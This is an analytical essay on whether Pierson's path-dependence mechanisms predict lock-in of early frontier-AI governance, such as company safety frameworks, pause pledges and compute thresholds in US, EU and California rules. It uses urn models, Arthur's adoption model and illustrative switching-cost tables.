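# Do Pierson's Four Path-Dependence Mechanisms Predict Lock-In of Early Frontier-AI Governance?

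## The four mechanisms and how to recognise lock-in

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws and voluntary promises that apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it is recent. Between 2023 and 2025, several developers published safety frameworks, which are policies for testing their models for dangerous abilities and responding to the results. Over the same years, the US federal government, the European Union and California wrote their first rules for such models.

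Early rules often outlive the circumstances that produced them. Political scientists attribute this partly to path dependence, in which an arrangement becomes harder to leave the longer people live with it. If that holds for AI, the pledges and rules of 2023 to 2025 could become too hard to abandon even after better ones are available. Whether it holds depends on four mechanisms: setup costs, learning effects, coordination effects and adaptive expectations. The economist Brian Arthur identified them for technologies, the economic historian Douglass North extended them to institutions, and the political scientist Paul Pierson applied them to politics.

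### Path dependence in the narrow sense

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses "path dependence" only for processes in which each step along a path makes further steps along it more likely. This happens when the benefit of the current option, relative to its alternatives, grows the longer or more widely people use it. Economists call this increasing returns, or positive feedback. Writers also use the term loosely to mean that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. Pierson rejects that usage partly because an earlier event can also provoke a reaction in the opposite direction.

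Pierson illustrates the idea with a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the red share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, an increase of almost seventeen percentage points. Drawing a red ball later, when the urn holds fifty of each colour, raises the share to only 51/101, an increase of about half a percentage point.

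The final share of red balls can vary widely from one run to another. After two draws the urn holds four balls, and the red share is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. After 98 draws, every number of reds from 1 to 99 is equally likely. Yet within any single run the share settles down, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total.

The urn, however, settles on a mixture of colours. The chance of drawing red equals red's share of the balls. With two red balls and one black, the next draw raises the red share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3. The average of those results is 2/3, the same as the current share, so red's lead does not tend to grow. Pierson concedes in a footnote that this proportionality is specific to the urn, and he suspects that models with only two possible end-states come closer to the essence of many path-dependent processes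 in society. One option can drive out the other only if the feedback is stronger than the urn's.

### How one option drives out another

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a model with that stronger feedback. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose technology A or B, and keep what they chose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person's payoff depends on their taste and on how many earlier arrivals picked the same technology.

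Take an adopter who prefers B by 10 units, and let each adopter by which A leads add 2 units to A's advantage. With A ahead by 4, the lead is worth 8 and this person still picks B. At a lead of 5 the options are level. At any lead of more than 5, even this adopter chooses A. Writing *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> for the numbers who have already chosen each technology, the B-lover defects when

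> 2 × (*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>) > 10.

From that point everyone chooses A, and every choice widens the lead. If the A-lovers' preference is equally strong, B likewise wins once it is more than 5 ahead. Before either side gets that far, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads against tails, and it is certain to reach one limit or the other eventually. With these numbers that takes 36 adopters on average, assuming that people follow their own taste when the two options are equally attractive to them.

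An observer who knows all the payoffs still cannot predict whether A or B will win, but can calculate the odds. In the symmetrical case, they are even. If the B-lovers preferred B by only 4 units, they would choose A once it led by 3, while the A-lovers would still choose B only once it led by 6. A would then win two times in three.

Timing also matters for policy, because the subsidy needed to bring B-lovers back to B grows with A's lead. At a lead of 6, A is worth 2 units more than B to a B-lover, so a subsidy of slightly over 2 would be enough. At a lead of 56, the difference is 102. Arthur makes this point when he writes that small taxes and subsidies stop working once the process has passed the limit.

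The winner need not be the better technology. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, reproduces another of Arthur's examples, in which technology A has a payoff of 10 for its first adopter and 19 for someone who joins after ninety others, while B's payoff starts at 4 and reaches 31 after ninety. Each newcomer compares A's payoff with B's initial 4 and chooses A, so B never gains the adopters it needs to reach 31. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a far-sighted owner of B would subsidise its early users. Arthur allows that both technologies can survive side by side where the gains from use level off.

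### Where the feedback comes from

The 2 units in the example represent any increase in an option's value as more people use it. Arthur traced such gains to four features of a technology and its surroundings.

Setup costs are the large initial outlay an arrangement requires, and a replacement would require another. A town with tram track can add a tram for little more than the price of the tram, and the more trams it runs, the less the track costs per passenger. To switch to buses, it would have to pay for a fleet and a depot before carrying any passengers. Pierson argues that people stay with an arrangement because the old investment still yields benefits, while the alternative needs a massive new investment before it yields more. He dislikes the phrase "sunk costs" because money already spent can't be recovered either way, so it isn't itself a reason to stay.

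Learning effects are gains in skill from using an arrangement. A typist with ten years on a QWERTY keyboard is fast on it and slow on any other, however well designed. Makers also learn, as in Arthur's example of supersonic aircraft, which engineers improved after gaining experience with the early designs in flight.

Coordination effects occur when one party gains from an arrangement because others use it too. Driving on the right, for example, is very useful to a motorist, but only because other drivers do it. In Arthur's version of the example, cars arrive on an island at about the same time. Some drivers keep left and others right, and when one side gets far enough ahead, the remaining drivers switch to it.

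With adaptive expectations, people back the arrangement they expect to prevail, which helps it prevail. For example, if voters who prefer a third candidate expect that candidate to lose, they vote for a front-runner instead, and the third candidate loses. Arthur thought such expectations could be self-fulfilling even when they had very little basis. Often they are based on precedent. Paul David's *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) uses the philosopher David Lewis's idea that people who need to match one another's behaviour do what they did last time, because each knows that the others remember it.

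### From technologies to political rules

North (1990), in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, credited the list to Arthur and argued that all four mechanisms apply to institutions, which he defined as the rules of the game, as distinct from the organisations that play it. His example of a setup cost is the US Constitution, which its framers had to create from scratch in 1787. Learning effects arise as organisations build up the skills that the existing rules reward, whether or not those skills benefit society. Coordination effects arise through contracts with other organisations and through investment in activities that complement the rules. As more contracts depend on a rule, people grow more confident that it will last.

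North emphasised sets of rules that fit together more than any single rule. He later came to doubt the parallel with technology, writing in *Five Propositions about Institutional Change* that path dependence in institutions does not come from increasing returns in the same way, and that small accidents do not typically redirect institutions as they can redirect technologies. He pointed instead to complementary rules, network effects and especially norms with deep cultural roots. The oldest rules for frontier AI are about three years old. On North's later view, they have had little time to develop such norms, and we should expect less lock-in than Arthur's model would suggest.

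Pierson adopted the list and added reasons why politics should be especially prone to path dependence. Much of politics consists of supplying public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for them. This takes collective action, which has high startup costs and depends on guesses about who else will join. Politics also has many binding institutions, and citizens cannot escape a bad law as easily as employees can leave a bad firm.

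Pierson treats power as a distinct source of feedback, one that is not on Arthur's list. Those who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour and so gain more authority. Opacity can let mistaken beliefs survive for a long time, because politics has nothing like a price to show that an arrangement is failing, let alone which part of it to repair.

Reversal is also harder because politicians have short time horizons and the drawbacks of a change usually come before its benefits. Pierson gives the example of David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who refused to spend political capital on a Social Security shortfall that he called "some other guy's problem". Finally, people who write rules often deliberately make them hard to change, using vetoes and supermajority requirements to bind their opponents and sometimes themselves.

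These reasons fit laws better than company promises. A statute binds even firms that dislike it, and repealing it takes a majority and often more, whereas a company can generally rewrite its own safety framework without anyone else's approval. So evidence that political arrangements in general are hard to change does not necessarily apply to voluntary pledges.

Some of Pierson's evidence also shows persistence without showing lock-in. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for single-sex groups). When he wrote, 26 were still above that threshold, some of them more than a century after their founding. But an association can last because its members like it, and a count of survivors doesn't show which ones lasted for that reason and which lasted because leaving had become too difficult.

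### What one can and cannot predict

Pierson's firm prediction is that an arrangement should become harder to change or leave as people build on it. Pressure that would have dislodged it early should fail later.

Arthur and Pierson both hold that nobody can predict which arrangement will win. In *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, Arthur recalled from his research that problems of this sort typically had more than one possible long-run outcome, and that historical accidents helped select among them. Even someone who understood the four mechanisms perfectly in early 2023 could not have deduced from them which design for AI rules would spread.

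The result is also not permanent. Pierson describes "bounded change", which continues along the path until something erodes or overwhelms the mechanisms that sustain it. North similarly argues that there were real alternatives at every step, and that the past only narrows the choice among them.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. If a rule survives, a supporter can call it lock-in, and if it falls, they can say that something overwhelmed the mechanisms. Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating how hard a rule would be to abandon before they check whether anyone abandoned it.

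### Lock-in, persistence and the switching-cost test

An arrangement persists if it is still in place, whatever the reason. Lock-in is the narrower case in which it stays because leaving it has become too difficult or expensive, even where a better one is available.

Railways show the difference. An old locomotive may stay in service because running it costs less than buying a new one. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the machine wears out. The gauge, or distance between the rails, has lasted longer. The engineer George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes still use it, even though engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge and none of the original gauge-specific equipment from the early nineteenth century remains in use. It persists because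 new wheels must fit the existing track, new track must fit the existing wheels, and a line that changed alone would cut itself off from its neighbours.

To tell the two apart in politics one needs to look at the decision itself. North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, describes people weighing what they can gain under the present rules against what they could gain by spending resources to alter them. The mechanisms fill in the cost side of that comparison. An actor stays while

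> new setup cost + lost skill + lost compatibility > gain from changing.

The left-hand side is the switching cost, which excludes past spending. Adaptive expectations have no separate term because they change the other terms. Compatibility depends on what others are expected to do next year, and a gain is worth less if the new arrangement looks unlikely to last.

Suppose a developer could replace its safety framework with one that suits it better. The figures in this table are invented and are in millions of dollars.

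| If the choice comes in | New setup cost | Lost skill | Lost compatibility | Switching cost | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | Leaves |
| Year 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | Stays |
| Year 4, skills out of date | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | Stays |
| Year 5, larger gain | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | Leaves |

In year 1 the developer has little to lose and would switch. By year 3 its staff have become good at running the old tests, and customers and regulators have organised their own procedures around the results. The developer would still gain 6 from the better framework but would now lose 9 by leaving the old one, so positive feedback has locked it in. Then new models make the old tests obsolete, and the staff's skill loses most of its value. The developer stays, but only narrowly. In year 5 the gain rises to 8, perhaps because competitors are releasing models faster,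 and the developer leaves.

If the gain had been zero in year 3, the framework would also have stayed, but only because the developer had nothing better to move to. The two cases look identical from outside, so a framework's survival alone is poor evidence of lock-in.

"Better" in this test means better for whoever decides. A developer may gain from dropping a safeguard that the public would want it to keep, and in that case lock-in protects the public. The decision-maker may also count only part of the gain. If a reform brings 2 units of benefit a year for six years, the total is 12, but a legislator voting on it who faces re-election in two years may count only the first 4.

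A veto rule, such as a two-thirds majority requirement, makes a law hard to change, but this difficulty does not grow over time. The rule can keep a law in place without increasing returns. The difficulty of changing a law therefore counts as evidence for the four mechanisms only if it grows with time or use.

### The arrangements under test

A safety framework usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Some frameworks also contain a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if adequate safeguards are not ready.

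Lawmakers have relied on a cruder measure, the compute threshold. This is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Training computation is a poor indicator of what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. A rule design such as a compute threshold or a duty to publish a safety framework becomes a regulatory template when later laws copy it.

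The main arrangements, with their starting dates, are these:

- July 2023: seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework with a pause pledge.
- October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with a reporting duty for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
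- December 2023: OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework.
- May 2024: sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within limits.
- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act entered into force, with extra duties for general-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
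- September 2025: California enacted SB 53, which obliges large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

### What each mechanism should leave visible

Each mechanism, if it is at work, should visibly affect what people do when they revise a rule or consider abandoning it. Outsiders can look for these effects even though they can't directly measure the switching cost for a company or legislature.

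| Mechanism | Expected traces | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Setup costs | Actors keep building on existing tests, teams and legal texts, and avoid replacements that need a fresh outlay | Actors replace whole arrangements quickly and cheaply |
| Learning effects | Work under the rule gets faster or better with practice, and that skill is of little use under another rule | Each new generation of models makes the skill obsolete, or staff carry it over easily |
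| Coordination effects | An actor gains when others keep the same rule and loses by leaving alone | An actor leaves alone at no loss, or gains precisely because others stay |
| Adaptive expectations | Actors invest in a rule because they expect it to last, and hold back when they doubt it | Actors comply but plan for its repeal, or forecasts of its survival change nobody's behaviour |

Some observations fit more than one row. A legislature that copies another's compute threshold may want its rules to match, which would be a coordination effect, or it may want to avoid drafting its own, which is a matter of setup costs. To tell which, one would ask what the legislature stands to lose if the original threshold changes, since it has a reason to follow the change only if it wanted matching rules.

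The small number of cases is a harder problem. Pierson admits that path-dependent explanations tend to involve many variables and few cases. Frontier AI has a handful of large developers, and not many more legislatures have rules aimed at them. One remedy he mentions is to examine intermediate stages as well as final outcomes. For AI, that means looking at each revision of a framework and each attempt to amend a law, and asking whether the change was harder to make than the one before.

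No published study appears to have tested all four mechanisms on frontier AI in this way. Existing work mostly takes lock-in as a premise. Charlotte Stix, in *Foundations for the Future* (2021), warned that new AI institutions would constrain or catalyse later governance, at a time when hardly anyone could forecast what governance AI would need. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) cites Pierson to support evaluating AI infrastructure before dependencies become hard to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) draws on him to discuss how early technical and governance decisions will shape AI's course. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, uses "governance lock-in" for regulators' narrow focus on direct environmental impacts. Its definition of lock-in is stricter than the one used here because it requires alternatives to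 be effectively out of reach.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) comes closest to Arthur's mathematics. It adapts his adoption equation to people who delegate their work to AI. The payoff from delegating is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a fixed bonus for each other person who delegates. Unlike in Arthur's version, quality can fall as adoption spreads, because errors go unnoticed. The payoff can therefore rise with adoption for a while and then decline. But the model covers only the habits of people who use AI, so it doesn't show whether rules for the companies that build it behave the same way.

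## The case that early AI governance is locking in

The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and that this freedom almost disappears once their choices are fixed in equipment, investment and habit. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes him to justify a close study of the first US Senate hearings on AI oversight, held in 2023 and 2024. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) concludes that the timing of a rule matters as much as its content.

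Winner was writing about technologies, however. The claim that the rules for a technology harden in the same way needs its own argument.

### Why the first institutions matter most

Charlotte Stix's *Foundations for the Future*, published a few months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, starts from the claim that different institutional designs create different path dependencies. For example, a government might set up a body to investigate AI systems or one to coordinate the work of other bodies. The first would hire inspectors, the second would build up committees and contacts, and each would use those resources to respond to new problems.

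Stix notes that governments facing unexpected change often fall back on existing institutions and legal texts because that is quicker than developing new ones. This makes the first AI institutions especially critical, since governments will use them to understand and respond to later AI systems.

Founders also gain an advantage over those who join later. In Stix's example of a coordinating body, the initial members will probably decide what it works on, and the best-resourced efforts are likely to dominate its common position. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) places African governments among the latecomers. Others are building the rules for advanced AI with little African input, and the paper warns of "governance dependency", in which those rules shape African AI systems without reflecting African priorities.

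Stix argues that deciding not to create an institution can also have lasting effects, so waiting doesn't avoid the problem. But she thinks building a new institution may be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one. If so, governments can work around a badly designed first agency by adding a second. Stix explains why the first choice matters, but says less about why changing it should get harder every year.

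### The race between policymakers and the industry

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, offers a reason. Steven Callander, of Stanford's business school, wrote this chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on the political economy of AI. It contains no equations, but its assumptions are clear:

- People learn what harm AI does mainly by using it, because laboratory tests reveal little about its effects on society.
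- They learn faster when the industry grows faster.
- As the industry grows, it also gains political power.
- It uses that power to stop or reshape regulation that it dislikes.

Policymakers who regulate immediately must choose rules before they know which are best, but if they wait to find out, they may no longer be able to impose the rules they choose. Earlier economic models dealt with whether policymakers could discover a harm before it occurred, while Callander examines whether they will still have the power to act once they discover it.

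A policymaker can identify the right rule too late to impose it. In an invented example, suppose the industry doubles in size each year. The policymaker needs 20 units of accumulated experience to identify the right rule, but can impose it only while the industry is smaller than 10.

| Year | Industry size | Accumulated experience | Knows the right rule? | Can impose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
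| 2 | 2 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | Yes | No |

If the industry had stayed at a size of 5, experience would have reached 20 in year 4, in time for the policymaker to act. But Callander thinks a blanket limit on market power would destroy innovation, so he would rather weaken the link between market power and political power. If only half of the industry's size counted politically, its strength in year 5 would be 8, and the policymaker could still impose the rule.

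That link depends on votes. Politicians can ignore people who are unaware of an issue or won't change their vote over it, but they listen to groups that can deliver votes. An industry's political strength depends on how many voters work in it or supply it, where they live, how much sympathy it attracts and how much money it has. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, since it became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle.

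The second part of Callander's argument concerns competition within the industry. The first companies in the market are also the first in politics, so if a newcomer with a different technical approach threatens to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers foresee this and stay close to the incumbents' approach, so the incumbents may never have to lobby. The first approach prevails, and others remain unexplored. Callander regards this as pure waste, whereas lock-in through learning at least leaves people with useful skills.

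In this argument, a technology locks in. Extending it to governance requires assuming that incumbents will defend a standard once it is law, because it protects them. There is some evidence that newcomers face rules modelled on incumbents' practices. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that the California and New York transparency laws essentially require documents like those the leading companies were already publishing voluntarily. That fits Callander's account, but legislators may also have chosen this requirement because it was cheap to meet and easy to enforce.

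### If power does most of the work

Callander's mechanism resembles a separate source of feedback that Pierson describes, in which actors use authority to gain more authority, so a small initial advantage may grow into a large one.

Pierson describes how such power becomes harder to see. At first the two sides are fairly evenly matched, and the winner has to impose its preference openly. Later the losing side expects defeat and stops resisting. Eventually it may even adopt the winner's view. A long period without attempts to reform a rule could therefore mean that everyone is content with it, that changing it is difficult, or that its opponents have given up.

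AI companies don't make laws, so Pierson's point applies to them directly only where they write their own rules, as with safety frameworks. For legislation they need the influence that Callander describes. If they have it, anyone who wants to reform a rule faces a further cost, that of defeating the companies that benefit from it. The test for staying with an arrangement then becomes:

> new setup cost + lost skill + lost compatibility + cost of defeating opponents > gain from changing.

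Suppose the first three terms add up to 3 and the gain is 6. While defeating the incumbents adds 1, the total is 4, which is less than the gain, so the reform goes ahead. If the incumbents grow until defeating them adds 4, the total is 7 and the rule stays. Lock-in has then grown over time, although none of the four mechanisms has become stronger.

Setup costs and lost skills make change harder for powerful and weak actors alike, whereas power asymmetries hold back weak actors and barely constrain incumbents. If power asymmetries are the main source of lock-in, we should expect the arrangements that suit the largest developers to last and the ones that constrain them to give way. A company's promise to pause development would be among the least secure, because the company can withdraw it.

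The remedies would differ too. Paying for new tests or retraining staff lowers the first two costs but doesn't weaken an incumbent's influence over the legislature. For that, reformers would need comparably powerful allies or a divided industry, which is one of Callander's hopes.

Power also makes the outcome less random than in Arthur's model. Ebbinghaus (2005), in *Can Path Dependence Explain Institutional Change?*, objects that the model gives every option the same initial chance and leaves out unequal resources and deliberate strategy. With those included, a reasonable guess is that the winning rule will be the one that best suits the companies with the most political resources.

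Researchers have had trouble showing that such resources decide outcomes. Pierson reviews the American evidence in *Goodbye to Pluralism?* (2015). One large study of lobbying found "virtually no linkage" between a group's resources and what it achieved. Another found that American business wasn't especially likely to win when it was united on an issue that had reached the political agenda.

Pierson thinks political scientists have mostly looked for political influence in the wrong places. If powerful groups can keep an issue from reaching a vote, a study of votes will miss their influence. That is plausible, but Callander's link between market size and political power still has little direct support. In *Introduction*, which opens the volume containing Callander's chapter, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues list a related open question: how researchers could detect the influence of early data-governance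 decisions on later lobbying and legislation.

### Opposite advice from the same fear

People who expect early rules to last disagree about whether to write them now. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues for acting early, on the grounds that regulation before deployment is the only chance to shape artificial general intelligence before it escapes human control. It also predicts that early rules will gain strength through network effects as others adopt them.

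Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, draws the opposite conclusion in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs and entrench incumbents, who are well placed to shape the rules. He would rely mostly on general law on fraud, contracts and injury, which judges can apply to AI case by case.

Winter and Bullock also want governments to hold back from heavy regulation but prepare for it. They argue that AI could transform society within ten years, on the scale of the industrial revolution or more, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Governments will still have to oversee a technology with major military uses, and building the capacity to do so takes years. Since regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", a government that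 commits too early may find it very hard to change course.

One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. Another is SB 1047, a California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another bill to correct the $100 million threshold.

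In the meantime, Winter and Bullock want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and improve security at AI companies. They support almost unlimited spending on this because AI may bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. They expect the burden on innovation to be negligible. They also want agencies to define which models a law covers, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can.

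Dickinson doubts that agencies can adapt so quickly. He argues that procedural requirements have made rulemaking so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly avoid it. If he is right, a definition written by an agency could also stay in force after it goes out of date.

Lock-in is a concern with deregulation as well. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock argue that such a moratorium would have been hard to undo because Congress passes so few laws, only 27 in 2023. For the same reason, Congress would have been unlikely to follow the moratorium soon with substantial federal rules.

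Preparing to regulate isn't neutral either, because an agency with expert staff and new powers may look for reasons to use them. On Pierson's account, it could also use its authority to gain more. To guard against this, Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected officials. They also left a major expansion of emergency powers off their list because governments could abuse it.

Their view of agencies is close to Callander's, who also doesn't claim to know the best rules. He suggests creating a dedicated AI agency early, or clearly assigning the job to an existing one, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly regulator. Supermajority requirements in the legislature would help shield the agency from political pressure, but would also make it harder to fix if its founders designed it badly.

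Much of the disagreement is about whether rules become difficult to change faster than the industry gains power. Waiting makes sense if a poor rule adopted today would be very hard to remove in three years and the companies would be little stronger by then. The case for acting now is better if the rule would be easy to amend but the companies might soon be strong enough to block any rule.

### What this view predicts

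If early AI governance is locking in, companies and legislatures should find its main commitments harder to change over time, and revisions to those commitments should become rarer and smaller. Counting new versions of a safety framework is a poor way to measure this, because the framework may need frequent technical updates while its main commitments stay the same. If commercial pressure failed to remove a pause pledge in its first year but equal pressure removed it in its third, the pledge would have become easier to abandon, which is the opposite of lock-in.

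If early governance is locking in, companies that start training frontier models later should also publish frameworks with capability thresholds similar to those of incumbents, and legislatures that act later should borrow existing compute thresholds. Copying alone is weak evidence of lock-in, because newcomers may copy just to save the trouble of drafting. It is stronger evidence when a newcomer copies a design that suits it badly because it expects a different design to put it at a disadvantage.

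Finally, if early governance is locking in, rejected alternatives should not return. Pierson expects a long period of positive feedback to close off options that were once viable. Two options that may have been closed off are a licensing system under which companies could develop only models already proven safe, and the broad moratorium on state laws. Bills are easy to reintroduce, so a new proposal would be weak evidence against lock-in unless it had a serious chance of passing.

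Comparing the two candidates also helps distinguish the effects of power from those of the four mechanisms. Setup costs, learning, coordination and expectations should work against both, because either candidate would disrupt arrangements that people have already built on. If power matters more, the candidate the largest developers favour should be more likely to return.

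## The case that early arrangements remain easy to change

Most of Pierson's evidence comes from party systems, constitutions and public policies, which many people must agree to change, whereas a company can change its own safety framework without anyone else's agreement. The argument that early arrangements remain easy to change is therefore strongest for the companies' pledges, and much of it comes from Pierson himself.

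### A policy with one owner

Pierson writes that people with property rights over a firm can generally "remake their organizations as they choose", because lines of authority are clear and the people in charge broadly agree that the firm should make money. Legislators, by contrast, want different things, and enough of them must support a reform at the same time.

Firms are also better than governments at getting rid of mistakes. Competition drives out badly organised firms, and managers who see an arrangement backfire can redesign it. A failing government agency rarely has a rival ready to take over its work. Pierson claims that competition and learning work even less well in politics than in markets, where an option with a head start can survive serious flaws.

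Suppose a developer's managers find that a test they promised in their framework delays each release by a month and that customers don't care about it. They can drop the test from the next version. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but no outside body has a general power to block revisions. Competition from rivals that never promised the test adds to the pressure to drop it.

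In this setting, a "mistake" is whatever hurts the owner, including a safeguard that protects the public but earns the company nothing. Competition may therefore lead companies to drop the promises that outsiders value most.

Managers also mostly lack the motive politicians have to make rules hard to reverse. Politicians' opponents may govern next, but no election can put a competitor in charge of a company's safety framework.

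Even so, actors can benefit from limiting their own power. In Pierson's example, a monarch lets parliament control taxation, and the economy grows faster because subjects no longer fear that he will seize their wealth. A developer could try something similar by giving an outsider the power to enforce its pause pledge. As long as the developer can rewrite the pledge alone, it has not bound itself in this way.

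Government rules vary in how easily they can be changed. The next president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress, so an order is almost as easy to undo as a company policy. Statutes are harder to change, but a legislature can sometimes change course more easily than a market could. Pierson mentions Britain's move to the metric system, which businesses deciding separately might never have managed. He considers it a modest case, because switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. Changing the number in a compute threshold looks like that kind of problem, unlike replacing a whole system of inspections.

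### Would a better rule find a backer?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis raise a more general objection to lock-in. They accept that early choices often persist, but some of these choices do no harm. Others turn out badly, but nobody could have known at the time, or fixing them would cost more than it is worth. They see a market failure only where people could have identified a better, affordable alternative and still failed to adopt it. They think such cases, which they call remediable, are rare because anyone who spots one can profit from fixing it.

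Arthur's example of an inferior winner shows how the owner of a better technology can keep a worse one from winning by subsidizing early adopters. Technology A at first offers each adopter a payoff of 10, and the eventually superior B offers only 4. Puffert gives the intermediate payoffs, which rise with every ten adoptions. While A has no users, B's owner can attract the first ten adopters by paying each of them slightly more than 6, the difference between the two payoffs. B's payoff then rises to 7, so the next ten adopters need slightly more than 3 each. After twenty adoptions B matches A, and after thirty it is ahead. The subsidies total a little over 90. If a hundred people adopt the same technology, their combined payoff is 1,750 with B and only 1,450 with A, so an owner who can charge later users has good reason to subsidize the early ones.

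Liebowitz and Margolis also reinterpret a favourite example of lock-in, the contest between two home video formats. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 with a one-hour tape and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which recorded for four hours. VHS led American sales within months, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Sony's early lead did not keep buyers who wanted longer recordings, and the owners of VHS had the money to promote it.

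Pierson replies that this reasoning does not apply to institutions. Nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for a better system of property law, because the benefits go to everyone. Far-sighted investors also depend on patents, property rights and capital markets, so their foresight can't explain how a society first gets those institutions.

His opponents concede part of this, allowing that the cost of changing an institution can prevent a correction even after experience has revealed something better. In their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) add that "less is known" about path dependence outside markets, and that people expect to find it in law, where courts follow precedent.

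A corporate safety framework has features of both a product and an institution. The developer in the earlier example would gain 6 from a better framework, but switching would cost it 9. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, it is right to stay, and there is no market failure. It is still locked in, because the switching cost keeps it there. They deny that this kind of lock-in is inefficient, but their critique gives no reason to think it is rare.

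Suppose the better framework would also reduce the risk to the public by an amount worth 10. The total gain would be 16, against a cost of 9. If the public paid the developer 4, the developer would have a net gain of 1 and the public a net gain of 6. A single large customer might make that deal. Millions of people probably won't, because each would be safer whether or not they paid, and no investor can collect the money from them.

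The framework's owner can therefore change it about as easily as a product, but its benefits are spread like those of a political institution. Investors may finance the safeguards that customers will pay for, but they have little reason to finance the rest. Joint promises such as the Seoul commitments are even harder to improve because they have no owner who could subsidise a better version, although any signatory can withdraw.

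To meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, a study of AI rules would have to name an alternative known at the time to be better, count every cost of switching to it, and explain why nobody arranged the switch. Pierson thinks this standard suits policymakers better than it suits people trying to explain events. A rule may be hard to abandon even if nobody could have known it was bad, and the reasons are worth finding. His point matters a good deal for AI because so few of the consequences were foreseeable in 2023.

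### Feedback does not guarantee lock-in

Early AI rules may not last even if they become more rewarding with use. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) uses variations on Pierson's urn model to show that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for early events to decide the long-run result.

In the variation that shows increasing returns are not sufficient, the urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing a maroon ball adds one ball of each colour. If that happens on the first draw, maroon's share rises from 1/3 to 2/5. Drawing a brown ball adds only brown balls, in batches that grow over time. Each colour becomes more likely after it is drawn, so both have increasing returns. But brown's are so much stronger that its share approaches 100% whatever happens early on.

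Page suspects that petrol cars won in this way. Steam, electric and petrol cars all benefited from wider use, and electric cars sold better at first. But drivers could carry petrol in a can to places without electricity, and most Americans lived in the countryside. He thinks petrol would probably win almost every time if history were rerun. Similarly, if all the developers end up with much the same safety framework, it may simply be the one that suits the industry.

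Another urn shows that path dependence does not require increasing returns. It starts with one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing a colour therefore makes that colour less likely on the next draw. Yet if the first ball is red, the combined share of red and maroon rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and early luck permanently affects that combined share. Rules that support each other can likewise produce path dependence even if none of them has increasing returns by itself.

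Page thinks researchers should pay more attention to whether one choice crowds out others. If people could happily use two kinds of keyboard, the popularity of one would not drive out the other. Compute thresholds can also coexist, because a developer can compare one estimate of its training computation with both the American and European thresholds. A pause pledge is more exclusive, since a company either promises to stop or doesn't.

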